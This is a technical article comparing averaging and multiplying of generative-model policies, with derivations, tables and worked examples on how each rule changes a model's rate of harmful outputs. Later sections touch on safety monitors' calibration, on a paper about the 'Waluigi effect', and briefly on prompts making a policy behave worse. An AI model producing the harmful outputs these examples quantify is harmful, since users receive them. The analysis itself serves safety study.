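# Averaging or multiplying: arithmetic and geometric mixing of policies and guidance signals in generative models

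## Two ways to combine probability distributions

A generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, assigns a probability to each possible output. Developers often want to combine two such models, or a model and a signal that steers it. Arithmetic mixing averages the probabilities, while geometric mixing multiplies them and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The two methods can give very different results, especially where the models disagree. If one model produces an output often and the other almost never does, the output keeps about half of its probability from the first model under an equally weighted average, but loses most of it under an equally weighted product.

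Both rules are widely used, often under other names. A service that sends each request to one of several models at random is averaging their distributions. Classifier-free guidance, which makes an image generator follow its text prompt more closely, multiplies distributions. Contrastive decoding, which steers a language model away from what a weaker model would write, also multiplies them, as does the usual form of reward training, which pushes a model towards highly rated outputs and penalises it for moving far from the original model. The choice matters for safety because a developer may want to blend a capable model with a more cautious one to remove harmful outputs while keeping useful ones.

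### Policies, tokens and logits

An *output* is a complete result from a model, such as a whole answer or a whole image. Given a prompt, a language model defines a distribution over outputs, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible answer and the probabilities add up to one. Researchers who train models with rewards call a model seen in this way a *policy*, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) does. Combining two policies depends only on the probability that each gives to each output, not on the models' internals.

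No language model stores a list of answers with probabilities beside them. It writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, including the probability of stopping at the end, as Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, set out:

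p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(stop | x)

If a model gives 0.5 to the first token, 0.2 to the second token after it, and 0.9 to stopping there, the two-token answer has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Answers can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them and nobody can write out the full distribution. Most methods therefore combine models one token at a time, which can give a different result from combining whole answers.

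The network first computes a raw score for each token, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function converts logits to probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each logit is the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, which doesn't affect the probabilities because the division cancels it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so methods that multiply policies usually work by adding and subtracting logits.

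### An example, and a measure of distance

Suppose a model can respond to a user's question with a helpful answer, a refusal or a harmful answer, and treat each of the three as a single output. Consider two hypothetical models. The base model gives these outputs probabilities of (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), in that order, and the cautious model gives them (0.50, 0.499, 0.001). The cautious model gives a harmful answer only once in a thousand responses, but it refuses about half the time.

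The standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

where the sum runs over all outputs. In words, draw outputs from P, and for each one take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under P than under Q; the KL divergence is the average of those logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

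The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters. With natural logarithms, KL(base‖cautious) is about 1.66, mainly because the base model produces the harmful answer 30% of the time, which is 300 times as often as the cautious model does. KL(cautious‖base) is only about 0.71, and it comes from the cautious model's extra refusals, since that model produces the harmful answer so rarely that it hardly affects the average. If the cautious model gave the harmful answer a probability of exactly zero, the first figure would be infinite and the second would barely change. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a form of reward training that uses a KL penalty to keep the new policy near a reference model, normally with the new policy as the first distribution.

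### The average

The *average* of two policies, which statisticians call a linear pool, is

average(x) = w₁ p₁(x) + w₂ p₂(x)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are not negative and sum to one. With equal weights the example gives about (0.55, 0.30, 0.15).

A simple way to sample from an average is to pick one of the models at random, using the weights as probabilities, and have it generate the whole answer. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial on energy-based models, that this avoids a calculation otherwise needed to average models whose scores are not yet proper probabilities. This method also shows why 15% of the answers are harmful, since the base model handles half the requests and gives harmful answers to 30% of those. Making the second model more cautious would hardly help, because the figure would still be 15% even if that model never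 gave a harmful answer.

### The product

The *product* of two policies, also called a logarithmic pool or geometric mixture, is

product(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ / Z

with weights as before. Z is the *normaliser*, the sum of the numerator over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With equal weights the exponents are one half, so the calculation starts by multiplying the two square roots for each outcome. This gives 0.548 for the helpful answer, 0.223 for the refusal and 0.017 for the harmful answer. They sum to 0.788, and dividing by that number gives about (0.69, 0.28, 0.02).

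The product reduces the probability of the harmful answer from 30% under the base model to about 2%, because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The logarithm for the harmful answer is −1.20 under the base model and −6.91 under the cautious one; their mean is −4.06, which corresponds to a probability of 0.017. One very low probability therefore lowers the result much more than it would if the probabilities themselves were averaged. If either policy gives an output zero probability, so does the product, however likely the other policy makes it. This is desirable when the output is harmful, but much less so when it is a good answer that one of the models happens to rule out.

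The helpful answer's probability of 0.69 is higher than under either original policy, which no average of the two could produce. Before rescaling, it was 0.548, between 0.50 and 0.60, and dividing by a normaliser below one raised it. The normaliser depends on the *overlap* of the policies, meaning how much probability they place on the same outputs. As Hinton (1999) noted in *Products of Experts*, it equals one when all the models are identical and is less than one otherwise. When the overlap is small, the rescaling is large, and if the policies share no outputs, the normaliser is zero and the product does not exist.

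A product can also be understood as a sampling procedure, though a less practical one. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes it as the chance of drawing the same output from all the models at once. Hinton had already given the corresponding procedure, in which every model generates an output independently and they all start again until their outputs match. In the example, the two models would match about 35% of the time, and the matching answers would be helpful in 86% of cases, refusals in 14% and harmful in fewer than one in a thousand. Hinton said the procedure is typically very inefficient, and for answers hundreds of tokens long, two models would almost never match.

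Those percentages differ from the equal product above because the procedure uses exponents of one instead of one half. Dai and Du describe each exponent as an inverse temperature, a setting that sharpens a distribution when it is high and flattens it when it is low. With exponents of one, combining two copies of the base model gives (0.78, 0.02, 0.20), a sharper policy than the original, although the second copy adds no information. When the exponents sum to one, combining two copies of a policy returns the same policy. Comparisons between averaging and multiplying are then easier to interpret, because any sharpening of the product comes from disagreement between the policies and not from the exponents.

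Dai and Du compare the two rules to logical operations. The product behaves like AND, keeping what is likely under both distributions, and the average behaves like OR, keeping what is likely under either. The KL divergence leads to the same distinction, depending on the order of its arguments. Chan and colleagues show that the average is the distribution Φ that minimizes the weighted sum of KL(pₖ‖Φ) over the policies pₖ, and that the product minimizes the weighted sum of KL(Φ‖pₖ). The first sum is infinite if Φ leaves out anything that one of the policies produces, so the average has to cover everything they produce. The second is infinite if Φ includes anything that one of the policies rules out, so the product can include only what they all allow.

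### Where the names come from

Machine learning papers usually call the average a *mixture of experts* and the product a *product of experts*. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs et al., 1991) trained a system of separate small networks, each of which learned to handle part of the training cases. The system divided a vowel recognition task into pieces that a very simple network could solve. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) arranged such experts in a tree, with gating networks that use a softmax to compute each expert's weight from the input. The probability of an output is the weighted sum of the experts' probabilities, which is the average defined above with weights that depend on the input.

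Hinton introduced the product of experts as an alternative to mixtures for high-dimensional data. He wrote that specifying the shape, pose, expression and lighting of a face takes about 35 numbers, and that a mixture cannot give a sharp distribution over all of them because mixing always makes distributions vaguer. In a product, each expert can enforce only one constraint. In a model of sentences, one expert could check that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number, and a sentence that broke either constraint would get a low probability. Hinton credited the weighted form to earlier work on logarithmic opinion pools, citing a 1986 survey by Genest and Zidek, and presented a way of training the experts together as his own contribution. Today's methods for multiplying policies mostly combine existing models or signals, which makes them closer to the older opinion pools.

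"Mixture of experts" has since acquired another meaning. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) presented both the mixture and the product of softmax outputs, but instead placed experts and gating networks inside the layers of a single deep network. Many of the largest language models now have layers of this type. For each token, a router selects a few of the layer's experts, and the sum of their outputs goes to the next layer. These outputs are not probabilities for answers, and the network as a whole still computes one distribution over the next token. A "mixture-of-experts model" in the current sense is therefore a single policy, and the name does not imply that it averages probability distributions.

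### Extrapolation and guidance

So far the weights have been between zero and one, which places the combination between the two policies. *Extrapolation* gives one policy a weight above one and the other a negative weight, with the two weights still summing to one. This moves the combination past the first policy, away from the second.

Guidance is the best-known case. Let p(x) be a model's distribution without some condition c, for example without the text prompt, and p(x|c) its distribution with the condition. The guided distribution is proportional to

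p(x|c)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ)

The number γ is the *guidance weight*. According to *Cola2* (2026), a paper on a language model that uses guidance, γ = 0 gives the distribution without the condition, values between 0 and 1 weaken the condition's effect, γ = 1 is ordinary conditional generation, and values above 1 amplify the effect. The formula is the product with weights γ and 1 − γ when γ is between 0 and 1, and an extrapolation when γ is above 1.

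*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023), which adapts the method from images to text, explains how the formula follows from Bayes' rule. An earlier technique, classifier guidance, used a separate classifier to estimate p(c|x), the probability that output x fits condition c, and sampled approximately from p(x) × p(c|x)^γ. By Bayes' rule, p(c|x) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x). Substituting this ratio gives the formula above, which needs no classifier because one model supplies both terms. In a language model, the calculation starts with the logarithms of the next-token probabilities without the prompt and adds γ times the difference that the prompt makes to them. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) applies the same calculation to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Dai and Du instead write the exponents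 as 1 + w and −w, so their w equals γ − 1, and w = 0 gives ordinary conditional generation.

The two distributions can also come from different models, rather than from the same model with and without a prompt. Suppose the cautious model replaces p(x|c), the base model replaces p(x), and γ = 2. Each outcome is then weighted by the square of its probability under the cautious model, divided by its probability under the base model. Rescaling these weights gives about (0.14, 0.86, 0.000001), which almost eliminates harm but also removes most of the help.

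This happens because each increase of γ by one multiplies an answer's probability, before rescaling, by the ratio of the cautious model's probability to the base model's. That ratio is 0.001/0.30, or about 0.003, for the harmful answer, 4.99 for the refusal and 0.83 for the helpful answer. The cautious model does less harm than the base model but also refuses more, and extrapolation amplifies both the wanted difference and the unwanted one. The odds of a refusal against a helpful answer grow about sixfold with each step.

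The average can also be extrapolated, but the result may not be a probability distribution. For example, twice the cautious probabilities minus the base probabilities is (0.40, 0.898, −0.298), which has a negative entry. One fix is to set the negative value to zero and rescale the rest, which gives about (0.31, 0.69, 0). The table shows the results of both rules as the weight on the cautious model rises and the weight on the base model falls, with the two weights summing to 1.

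| Weight on cautious model | Multiplying (helpful, refusal, harmful) | Averaging (helpful, refusal, harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.50, 0.499, 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.14, 0.86, 0.000001 | 0.31, 0.69, 0 (clipped) |
| 3 | 0.03, 0.97, under 0.000001 | 0.19, 0.81, 0 (clipped) |

At a weight of 2, the clipped average looks better on both counts, with no harm and twice as much help. However, it can no longer be sampled by picking one of the two models at random, because the other weight is −1 and a probability can't be negative. Sampling now requires the probabilities of the outputs under both policies. Harm is exactly zero because clipping removes every output that the base model makes more than twice as likely as the cautious model does, whether or not the output is harmful.

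Extrapolating by multiplication never produces negative values, but it can fail in another way when the outputs are continuous, as images are. Dividing by a distribution that thins out quickly can leave an infinite total, so the result cannot be normalised. For two bell curves with the same centre, Dai and Du's condition for avoiding this amounts to requiring that (γ − 1)/γ times the variance of the first be smaller than the variance of the second. Guidance meets this condition at every γ if the prompt narrows the range of outputs, as prompts normally do. Two separately trained models, one to follow and one to avoid, are not guaranteed to meet it.

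## What the mathematics guarantees for averages and products

The average and the product both minimise a weighted sum of KL divergences between the result and the policies being combined, but with the two distributions in opposite orders inside the divergence. Most proven results about the two rules, including those on how each treats harmful outputs, follow from this difference or from the formulas it produces.

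### Deriving the two rules

Take policies p₁, …, pₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to one, and let q be any candidate for the combined policy. Write g(x) for p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ, so that the product is g(x)/Z. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, expand the weighted sum of divergences as follows:

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(q‖pᵢ) = Σₓ q(x) log q(x) − Σₓ q(x) log g(x) = KL(q‖product) − log Z

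The first step holds because the weights sum to one, and the second replaces g(x) with Z times the product. Only KL(q‖product) depends on q. It is zero when q is the product and positive otherwise, so the product is the unique minimiser and −log Z is the distance that remains. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information from coincidences*, uses −log Z to measure how far apart several distributions are. For the base and cautious models of the earlier example, Z is 0.788 and the remaining distance is about 0.24. This distance becomes infinite when two policies share no outputs.

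A similar rearrangement works for the average:

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖q) = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖average) + KL(average‖q)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q is the average. The remaining distance in the example is about 0.18. With two equally weighted policies, it cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69), because the average gives every output at least half the probability that either policy gives it. The product has no such upper limit, and its worst failures occur when −log Z is large.

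### From the minimum to the maximum

Both rules belong to a larger family. The α-divergence is a measure of distance with an adjustable number α:

D_α(q‖p) = [1 − Σₓ q(x)^α p(x)^(1−α)] / [α(1−α)]

It approaches KL(q‖p) as α approaches 1, and KL(p‖q) as α approaches 0. Chan and colleagues prove that for every other α, the policy that minimises the weighted sum of D_α(q‖pᵢ) is a generalised mean,

q(x) = [Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x)^τ]^(1/τ) / Z, with τ = 1 − α.

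Their proof sets the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. At the minimum, q(x)^(α−1) × Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x)^(1−α) must be the same for every output, and solving for q(x) gives the formula. The objective is strictly convex, so there is only one solution.

Setting τ to 1 gives the average, and letting τ approach 0 gives the product. At the two extremes, the rule takes the smallest or the largest of the policies' probabilities for each output and then rescales. For the base model (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) and the cautious model (0.50, 0.499, 0.001), with equal weights, five members of the family give these results:

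| Rule | τ | Helpful | Refusal | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| Product | 0 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Average | 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Maximum | +∞ | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Chan and colleagues call the rules with τ at or below zero consensus-seeking and those with τ above zero coverage-seeking. In this example, a lower τ is better because it gives more help, fewer refusals and less harm. This depends on the two models assigning similar probabilities to the helpful answer and different probabilities to the harmful one. The order reverses when they instead assign similar probabilities to the harmful answer.

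### Vetoes and coverage

An average gives every output at least wᵢ times the probability that policy i gives it, whereas in a product any policy can veto an output by giving it zero probability. In practice this veto is only partial, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, and Lee and colleagues assume throughout that all probabilities are positive. Its strength depends on the policy's weight. With a weight of 0.5, a policy must make an output 100 times less likely to make it ten times less likely in the product, before rescaling. With a weight of 0.1, the same tenfold reduction requires a factor of ten billion. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a two-outcome example in which the equally weighted product of (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.03, 0.97). The first outcome is about 30 times more likely than under the first policy, but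 still far below the 0.25 that an average would give it.

### Updating on shared evidence

Suppose new information multiplies every policy's probability for output x by the same factor L(x), and each policy is then rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. In Bayesian updating, L(x) is the likelihood of the evidence. For a filter, L(x) is zero for blocked outputs and one for the rest. Statisticians call a combination rule *externally Bayesian* if updating the policies and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then updating.

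Because the weights in the product sum to one, updating every policy on the same evidence before multiplying gives the same result as updating the product afterwards. If L(x) is the likelihood of the evidence, the separate updates contribute L(x)^w₁ × … × L(x)^wₙ, which equals L(x). The same algebra covers guidance, whose weights γ and 1 − γ also sum to one. The equivalence fails if two policies each have an exponent of one, because the evidence then counts twice.

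In the running example, a filter that blocks the harmful answer gives the helpful answer a probability of 0.71 under the product, whether the filter comes before or after the combination. Under the average, the probability is 0.68 if the filter comes first and 0.65 if it comes last. The filter removes 30% of the base model's outputs and almost none of the cautious model's, so 59% of what remains after filtering the average comes from the cautious model. *Combining Evidence* (2022) shows that the average obeys Bayes' rule if each policy's weight is also multiplied by the probability that the policy gave to the evidence. In the example, the weights become 0.41 and 0.59, and averaging the filtered policies with those weights gives 0.65, the same as filtering last.

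*Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports a converse theorem. If a rule is externally Bayesian and scores each output using only that output and the policies' probabilities for it, the rule must be a product with weights that sum to one, possibly multiplied by a fixed function of the output. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) relies mainly on the externally Bayesian property to argue for the product when several language models each supply a prior distribution for a statistical analysis.

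The argument holds only if all the policies share the same evidence. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out that Franz Dietrich derived a different multiplicative rule from a Bayesian model in which each source brings its own independent information. The paper's own proposed rule is not externally Bayesian, which it treats as acceptable for separately supplied information. So the axiom settles the choice for a shared filter or a shared likelihood, but not when the policies are based on different information.

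### Merging outcomes

The category "harmful" covers many different answers. A developer can calculate its combined probability by combining the policies answer by answer and adding up the results, or by adding up each policy's probabilities first and then combining the totals. If a rule gives the same probability both ways, it has what *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls the marginalisation property.

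Averaging gives the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after mixing, because the order of two sums doesn't matter. This isn't generally true of the product, because the sum of geometric means usually differs from the geometric mean of the totals. In the running example, merging the helpful answer and the refusal into one "safe" outcome before multiplying changes the product's probability of harm from 2.2% to 2.0%. The difference is small here but can be very large in other cases.

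*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) cites results by McConway and Wagner from the early 1980s about rules that always return a proper probability distribution. Of these rules, only the average both applies one formula to every event separately and preserves any distribution on which all the members agree. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the only formula that is both externally Bayesian and consistent under merging is the trivial one that gives a single policy all the weight.

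Some philosophers and statisticians deny that consistency under merging is a virtue. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, the man should stop trusting that professor about where Nixon lives. A fixed-weight rule that is consistent under merging ignores the extraterrestrial answers when it combines the answers about residence, so it wastes evidence about reliability. Dennis Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, objected more generally that a combined distribution isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

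These objections concern beliefs, and they matter less for a generative model, which produces outputs from the combined distribution. For such a model, failing under merging is a practical problem. Whether two wordings of the same advice count as one output or two is arbitrary to the user, but it changes how often a product of distributions yields harmful answers.

Exponents that sum to more than one cause a related problem. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* notes that changing the exponent never alters which of two individual outcomes is more likely, but can alter which of two groups is more likely. Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.4 and two wordings of a safe answer 0.3 each. Multiplying three copies of the policy, each with an exponent of one, raises the harmful answer's probability to 0.54 and lowers the safe answer's total from 0.6 to 0.46, making the harmful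 answer more likely than the safe one.

If each policy chooses an answer's language and tone independently, their product does too, because a product of factorised distributions also factorises. Their average usually makes language and tone correlated. Suppose one policy writes in English 90% of the time and formally 90% of the time, and the other does each 10% of the time. Their equal average does each half the time, but does both 41% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because an English answer probably came from the first policy, which usually writes formally.

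### Calibration

A policy's probabilities can also serve as estimates, as when two monitors each estimate the chance that an answer is harmful. An estimator is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8, the event happens 80% of the time. The average of two different calibrated estimators is never calibrated.

The proof is short. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let X₁ and X₂ be the two calibrated estimates, and let A be their average. Calibration implies that the mean of Y × X₁ equals the mean of X₁², and likewise for X₂. Therefore

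mean(Y × A) = ½ mean(X₁²) + ½ mean(X₂²) = mean(A²) + ¼ mean((X₁ − X₂)²)

If the average A were calibrated, the mean of Y × A would equal the mean of A². It is larger unless the two estimates always coincide, which means that Y rises faster than A. The average is therefore underconfident, staying too close to the overall frequency of the event. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved the general result for weighted averages in 2010.

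Averaging loses confidence when the two estimates rest on different evidence. Suppose half of all answers are harmful, and two monitors notice independent clues and each report a 0.8 probability of harm. Each clue multiplies the odds of harm by four, so the correct odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, while the average is still 0.8. A product with exponents of one gives the correct 0.94, but a product with exponents of one half gives 0.8, because it returns any value on which the monitors agree.

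Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each formula gives the correct probability for a yes/no question. Averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases and only one applies. Multiplying with exponents of one is correct when the reports come from independent evidence and a shared prior of one half. Any other prior requires a correction so that it isn't counted twice. Multiplying with exponents of one half is correct when both reports repeat the same evidence. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the three formulas give 0.55, 0.63 and 0.57. All three results exceed one half, so a test that only checks yes/no decisions at that threshold can't distinguish the rules.

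Exponents of one are risky because the evidence may be less independent than it looks. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked two commercial models, from Anthropic and Google, how strongly various features predict outcomes such as house prices. Each answer was an estimate with a bell curve of uncertainty around it. Multiplying K such curves, each with an exponent of one, divides the variance by K. Zou and Liu prove that this reduction is exactly right if the errors are independent. If all the estimates share a bias, the combined curve concentrates around the wrong value as K grows, and the chance that its stated interval contains the true value falls to zero.

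The errors in the experiment were far from independent, with a correlation between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated draws, the two companies' models and rephrased prompts. Averaging 20 draws was no more accurate than using one. Exponents of 1/K would have avoided the false precision, because the product of K equally wide bell curves then has the same width as each of them. But no choice of exponents removes a shared bias. Zou and Liu measured errors on regression problems, and harmful tendencies may be less strongly correlated. Even so, a developer who multiplies two models trained on similar data can't treat their agreement as two independent judgements.

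### An average's risk is the average of the risks

Call the total probability that a policy gives to harmful outputs its *risk*. If H is the set of harmful outputs, the risk of the average is

Σ_{x in H} Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_{x in H} pᵢ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ × risk(pᵢ)

The result is exact and holds for any definition of harm, including one the developer has never written down. It also holds for any numerical score that depends only on the output. Chan and colleagues apply it to accuracy and conclude that an average of two language models can't be more accurate in expectation than the better of the two.

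The risk of an average therefore always lies between the risks of its safest and riskiest members. The formula also explains why harm in the running example stays near 15% no matter how cautious the second model becomes.

### A product can be riskier than every member

The product has neither guarantee. The following pair of policies shows how badly it can do. Each chooses between two safe answers and a harmful one, in that order:

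- Policy A: (0.800, 0.001, 0.199)
- Policy B: (0.001, 0.800, 0.199)

Suppose one policy gives two safe answers and a harmful one probabilities of (0.800, 0.001, 0.199), and another gives them (0.001, 0.800, 0.199). Their average also gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.199. In the equal-weight product, each safe answer gets √(0.800 × 0.001) ≈ 0.028 before rescaling, while the harmful answer stays at 0.199. Dividing by the total, 0.256, gives about (0.11, 0.11, 0.78), so the probability of harm rises from about 20% to 78%.

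Each policy gives almost no probability to the safe answer the other prefers, so the harmful answer is the only one to which both give substantial probability. The product favors such shared answers whether or not they are good. If the policies instead share their safe answer and differ in their harmful ones, as with (0.800, 0.199, 0.001) and (0.800, 0.001, 0.199), where only the first answer is safe, the product lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 0.20 to 0.03.

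The other generalised means show the same effect. For policies A and B, the minimum has a risk of 0.99 even though it did best in the earlier table, while the maximum, which did worst there, has a risk of 0.11, lower than either policy's own.

A bound on the damage follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which implies that g(x) is never larger than Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x). Adding up over the harmful outputs and dividing by the normaliser gives

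risk(product) = Σ_{x in H} g(x) / Z ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ × risk(pᵢ) / Z

The product's risk is at most the average risk divided by the normaliser. For policies A and B the bound is exact, since 0.199/0.256 is 0.78. For the base and cautious models it allows a risk of 0.19 when the true risk is 0.02, because it does not account for the cautious model's near-veto. Hölder's inequality gives a tighter bound that replaces the arithmetic mean of the members' risks with their geometric mean, and this yields the correct 0.02.

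Both bounds depend on the normaliser, and the members' risks alone imply no useful limit. Suppose two policies each have a 1% risk, and each gives its own preferred safe answer with probability about 0.99 and the other's with probability one in a million. Their equally weighted product is harmful 83% of the time. The normaliser is then about 0.012, so the bound still holds but hardly rules anything out. A developer would therefore need to know how much the policies overlap as well as their individual risks. The overlap is easy to compute for the next token. In Balsubramani's experiments with language models, statistics based on the normaliser separated prompts on which the distributions being combined agreed from those on which they disagreed, without labelled data.

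For policies A and B, counting the two safe answers as one outcome removes the problem. Both policies become (0.801, 0.199), their product is the same distribution, and the risk returns to 0.199. Only how finely the developer divides the outputs has changed. For example, the two safe answers might give the same advice, one in prose and the other as a list, while the harmful answer is a fixed text that both models have memorised. A product over exact wordings then penalises the safe answers for their difference in style but does not penalise the shared harmful text.

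The same failure can occur with continuous outputs. If two policies' outputs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −3 and 3, each policy puts about 2% of its probability between −1 and 1. Their equally weighted product is a bell curve centred at 0, with 68% of its probability in that range. Huang considers a related property an advantage of the product, citing a proof by Carvalho and colleagues that it is the only rule guaranteed to preserve *log-concavity*, a condition that gives a distribution a single peak and makes some sampling methods easier. The average of the two curves has two peaks, each where one of the policies often produces outputs. The product's single peak is at 0, where both policies rarely produce outputs, and this is harmless only if the outputs between the two original peaks are good.

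### What it means for every member to be "better off"

Lee and colleagues give a different argument for the product. They model a neural network as a combination of component policies, which they call subagents, and ask whether joining the combination can benefit all of them. Language models learn by raising the log-probability of their training text, so the paper measures a component's welfare by the log-probability that it gives to the outputs. The welfare gap of component i in a combined policy P is

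Δᵢ = E_P[log pᵢ] − E_pᵢ[log pᵢ] = H(pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖pᵢ)

where E_P is the expected value over outputs drawn from P, and H is *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A positive gap means that P's outputs are, on average, more probable according to component i than that component's own outputs are.

An average of different policies cannot make one component better off without making another worse off, because the weighted sum of the gaps is negative. Averaging different distributions produces a distribution with more entropy than its members have on average, so the terms H(pᵢ) − H(P) have a negative weighted sum. The KL terms only lower the total further, so at least one gap must be negative.

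When there are only two outcomes, a product of two different policies can't benefit both members either. The product's probability for the first outcome lies strictly between the members' probabilities, so it moves each member towards the other. A member benefits only if this makes the outcome it already favours more likely, which can't happen for both.

With three or more outcomes, a product can benefit every member. A simple case of the paper's construction uses the policies (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.100). Their equally weighted product is about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011), and both gaps are about +0.13, compared with about −0.23 under the average. But the paper also proves that some sets of policies have no positive weights under which every member gains.

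These theorems are correct, but we can infer little about safety from the welfare measure. A component's expected log-probability is highest when the combined policy always produces that component's most likely output. In the example just given, both components gain because the product concentrates on the outcome both already make most likely. If that outcome is harmful, the product raises the probability of harm from 90% to 98%, yet both components count as better off.

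The earlier examples also show that calling an average or product beneficial means only that its outputs are typical of its members. For the base and cautious models, the product cuts harm from the base model's 30% to 2%, but both welfare gaps are negative, at about −0.14 and −0.13. For policies A and B, the gap is about −1.5 under the product and −2.7 under the average. The product is better by this measure, even though its risk is 0.78, compared with 0.199 for the average.

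Lee and colleagues also draw a conclusion about the "Waluigi effect" in alignment, the observation that training a model to have a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to elicit. Suppose a policy is a product of components, and training raises the weight of a benevolent one. If the overall policy must stay close to where it started, something has to offset the increase. They prove that if no component aligned with the benevolent one loses weight, and the increase is large enough compared with the permitted change, then components that oppose it must gain weight. They also prove that, for small changes within a fixed KL budget, bringing out the opposing component and then suppressing it reduces harmful outputs more than reinforcing the benevolent component alone.

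Both results assume a particular decomposition. Another theorem in the same paper shows that any policy with positive probabilities can be written as a product of components in infinitely many ways, so the existence of a decomposition is not evidence that a trained model contains a benevolent or a hostile component. Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline whose components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona.

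## Combining next tokens is not combining whole answers

The results in the previous section concern whole answers, but most methods combine models one token at a time. Averaging token by token no longer guarantees that the combined risk equals the average of the models' risks, and multiplying token by token can favour answers that one of the models almost never gives.

### Averaging token by token

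Instead of picking one policy at random to write the whole answer, a developer can sample from the average one token at a time, but only by changing the weights along the way. If x is the text so far, the probability of the next token v is

average(v | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) pᵢ(v | x), with wᵢ(x) = wᵢ pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(x)

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that policy i starts its answer with x. The second formula updates the starting weights wᵢ by Bayes' rule, as in the previous section, treating the text so far as evidence about which policy is writing.

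Suppose a safe policy has weight 0.9 and an unsafe one has weight 0.1, and each of an answer's first three tokens is ten times likelier under the unsafe policy. The odds that the unsafe policy is generating the answer start at 1 to 9 and grow tenfold with each token, so its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.53, then 0.92, then 0.99. This adds no harm overall, because the unsafe policy still generates only one answer in ten. The update only ensures that the same policy generates the whole answer.

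Using fixed token weights amounts to picking a policy afresh for each token. If the unsafe policy has a weight of 0.1, it supplies on average a tenth of the tokens in every answer, whereas under an average over whole answers it writes a tenth of the answers in full. Fixed token weights can therefore make a particular harmful text much rarer. Suppose the text is ten tokens long, and the unsafe policy gives each token a probability of 0.9 while the safe policy gives it 0.09. The average over whole answers produces the text about 3.5% of the time. With fixed token weights, each token has a probability of 0.171, so the whole text appears about twice in 100 million answers. Fixed token weights also suppress any other long text that only one of the policies tends to write, including useful text.

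Fixed weights can also create harm that neither policy causes alone. Suppose one policy always recommends 500 mg of drug A, another always recommends 5 mg of drug B, and both recommendations are safe. Averaging whole answers is also safe. But if each policy names its usual drug even after the other's dose, equal token weights produce "500 mg of drug B" a quarter of the time. Real models adapt to the preceding text, so such mismatches are less common but still possible.

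### When the prompt changes the weights

Suppose a service picks a policy at random for each request, without looking at the prompt, and picks the unsafe policy one time in ten. A clever prompt may make either policy behave worse, but it can't raise the chance of getting the unsafe one.

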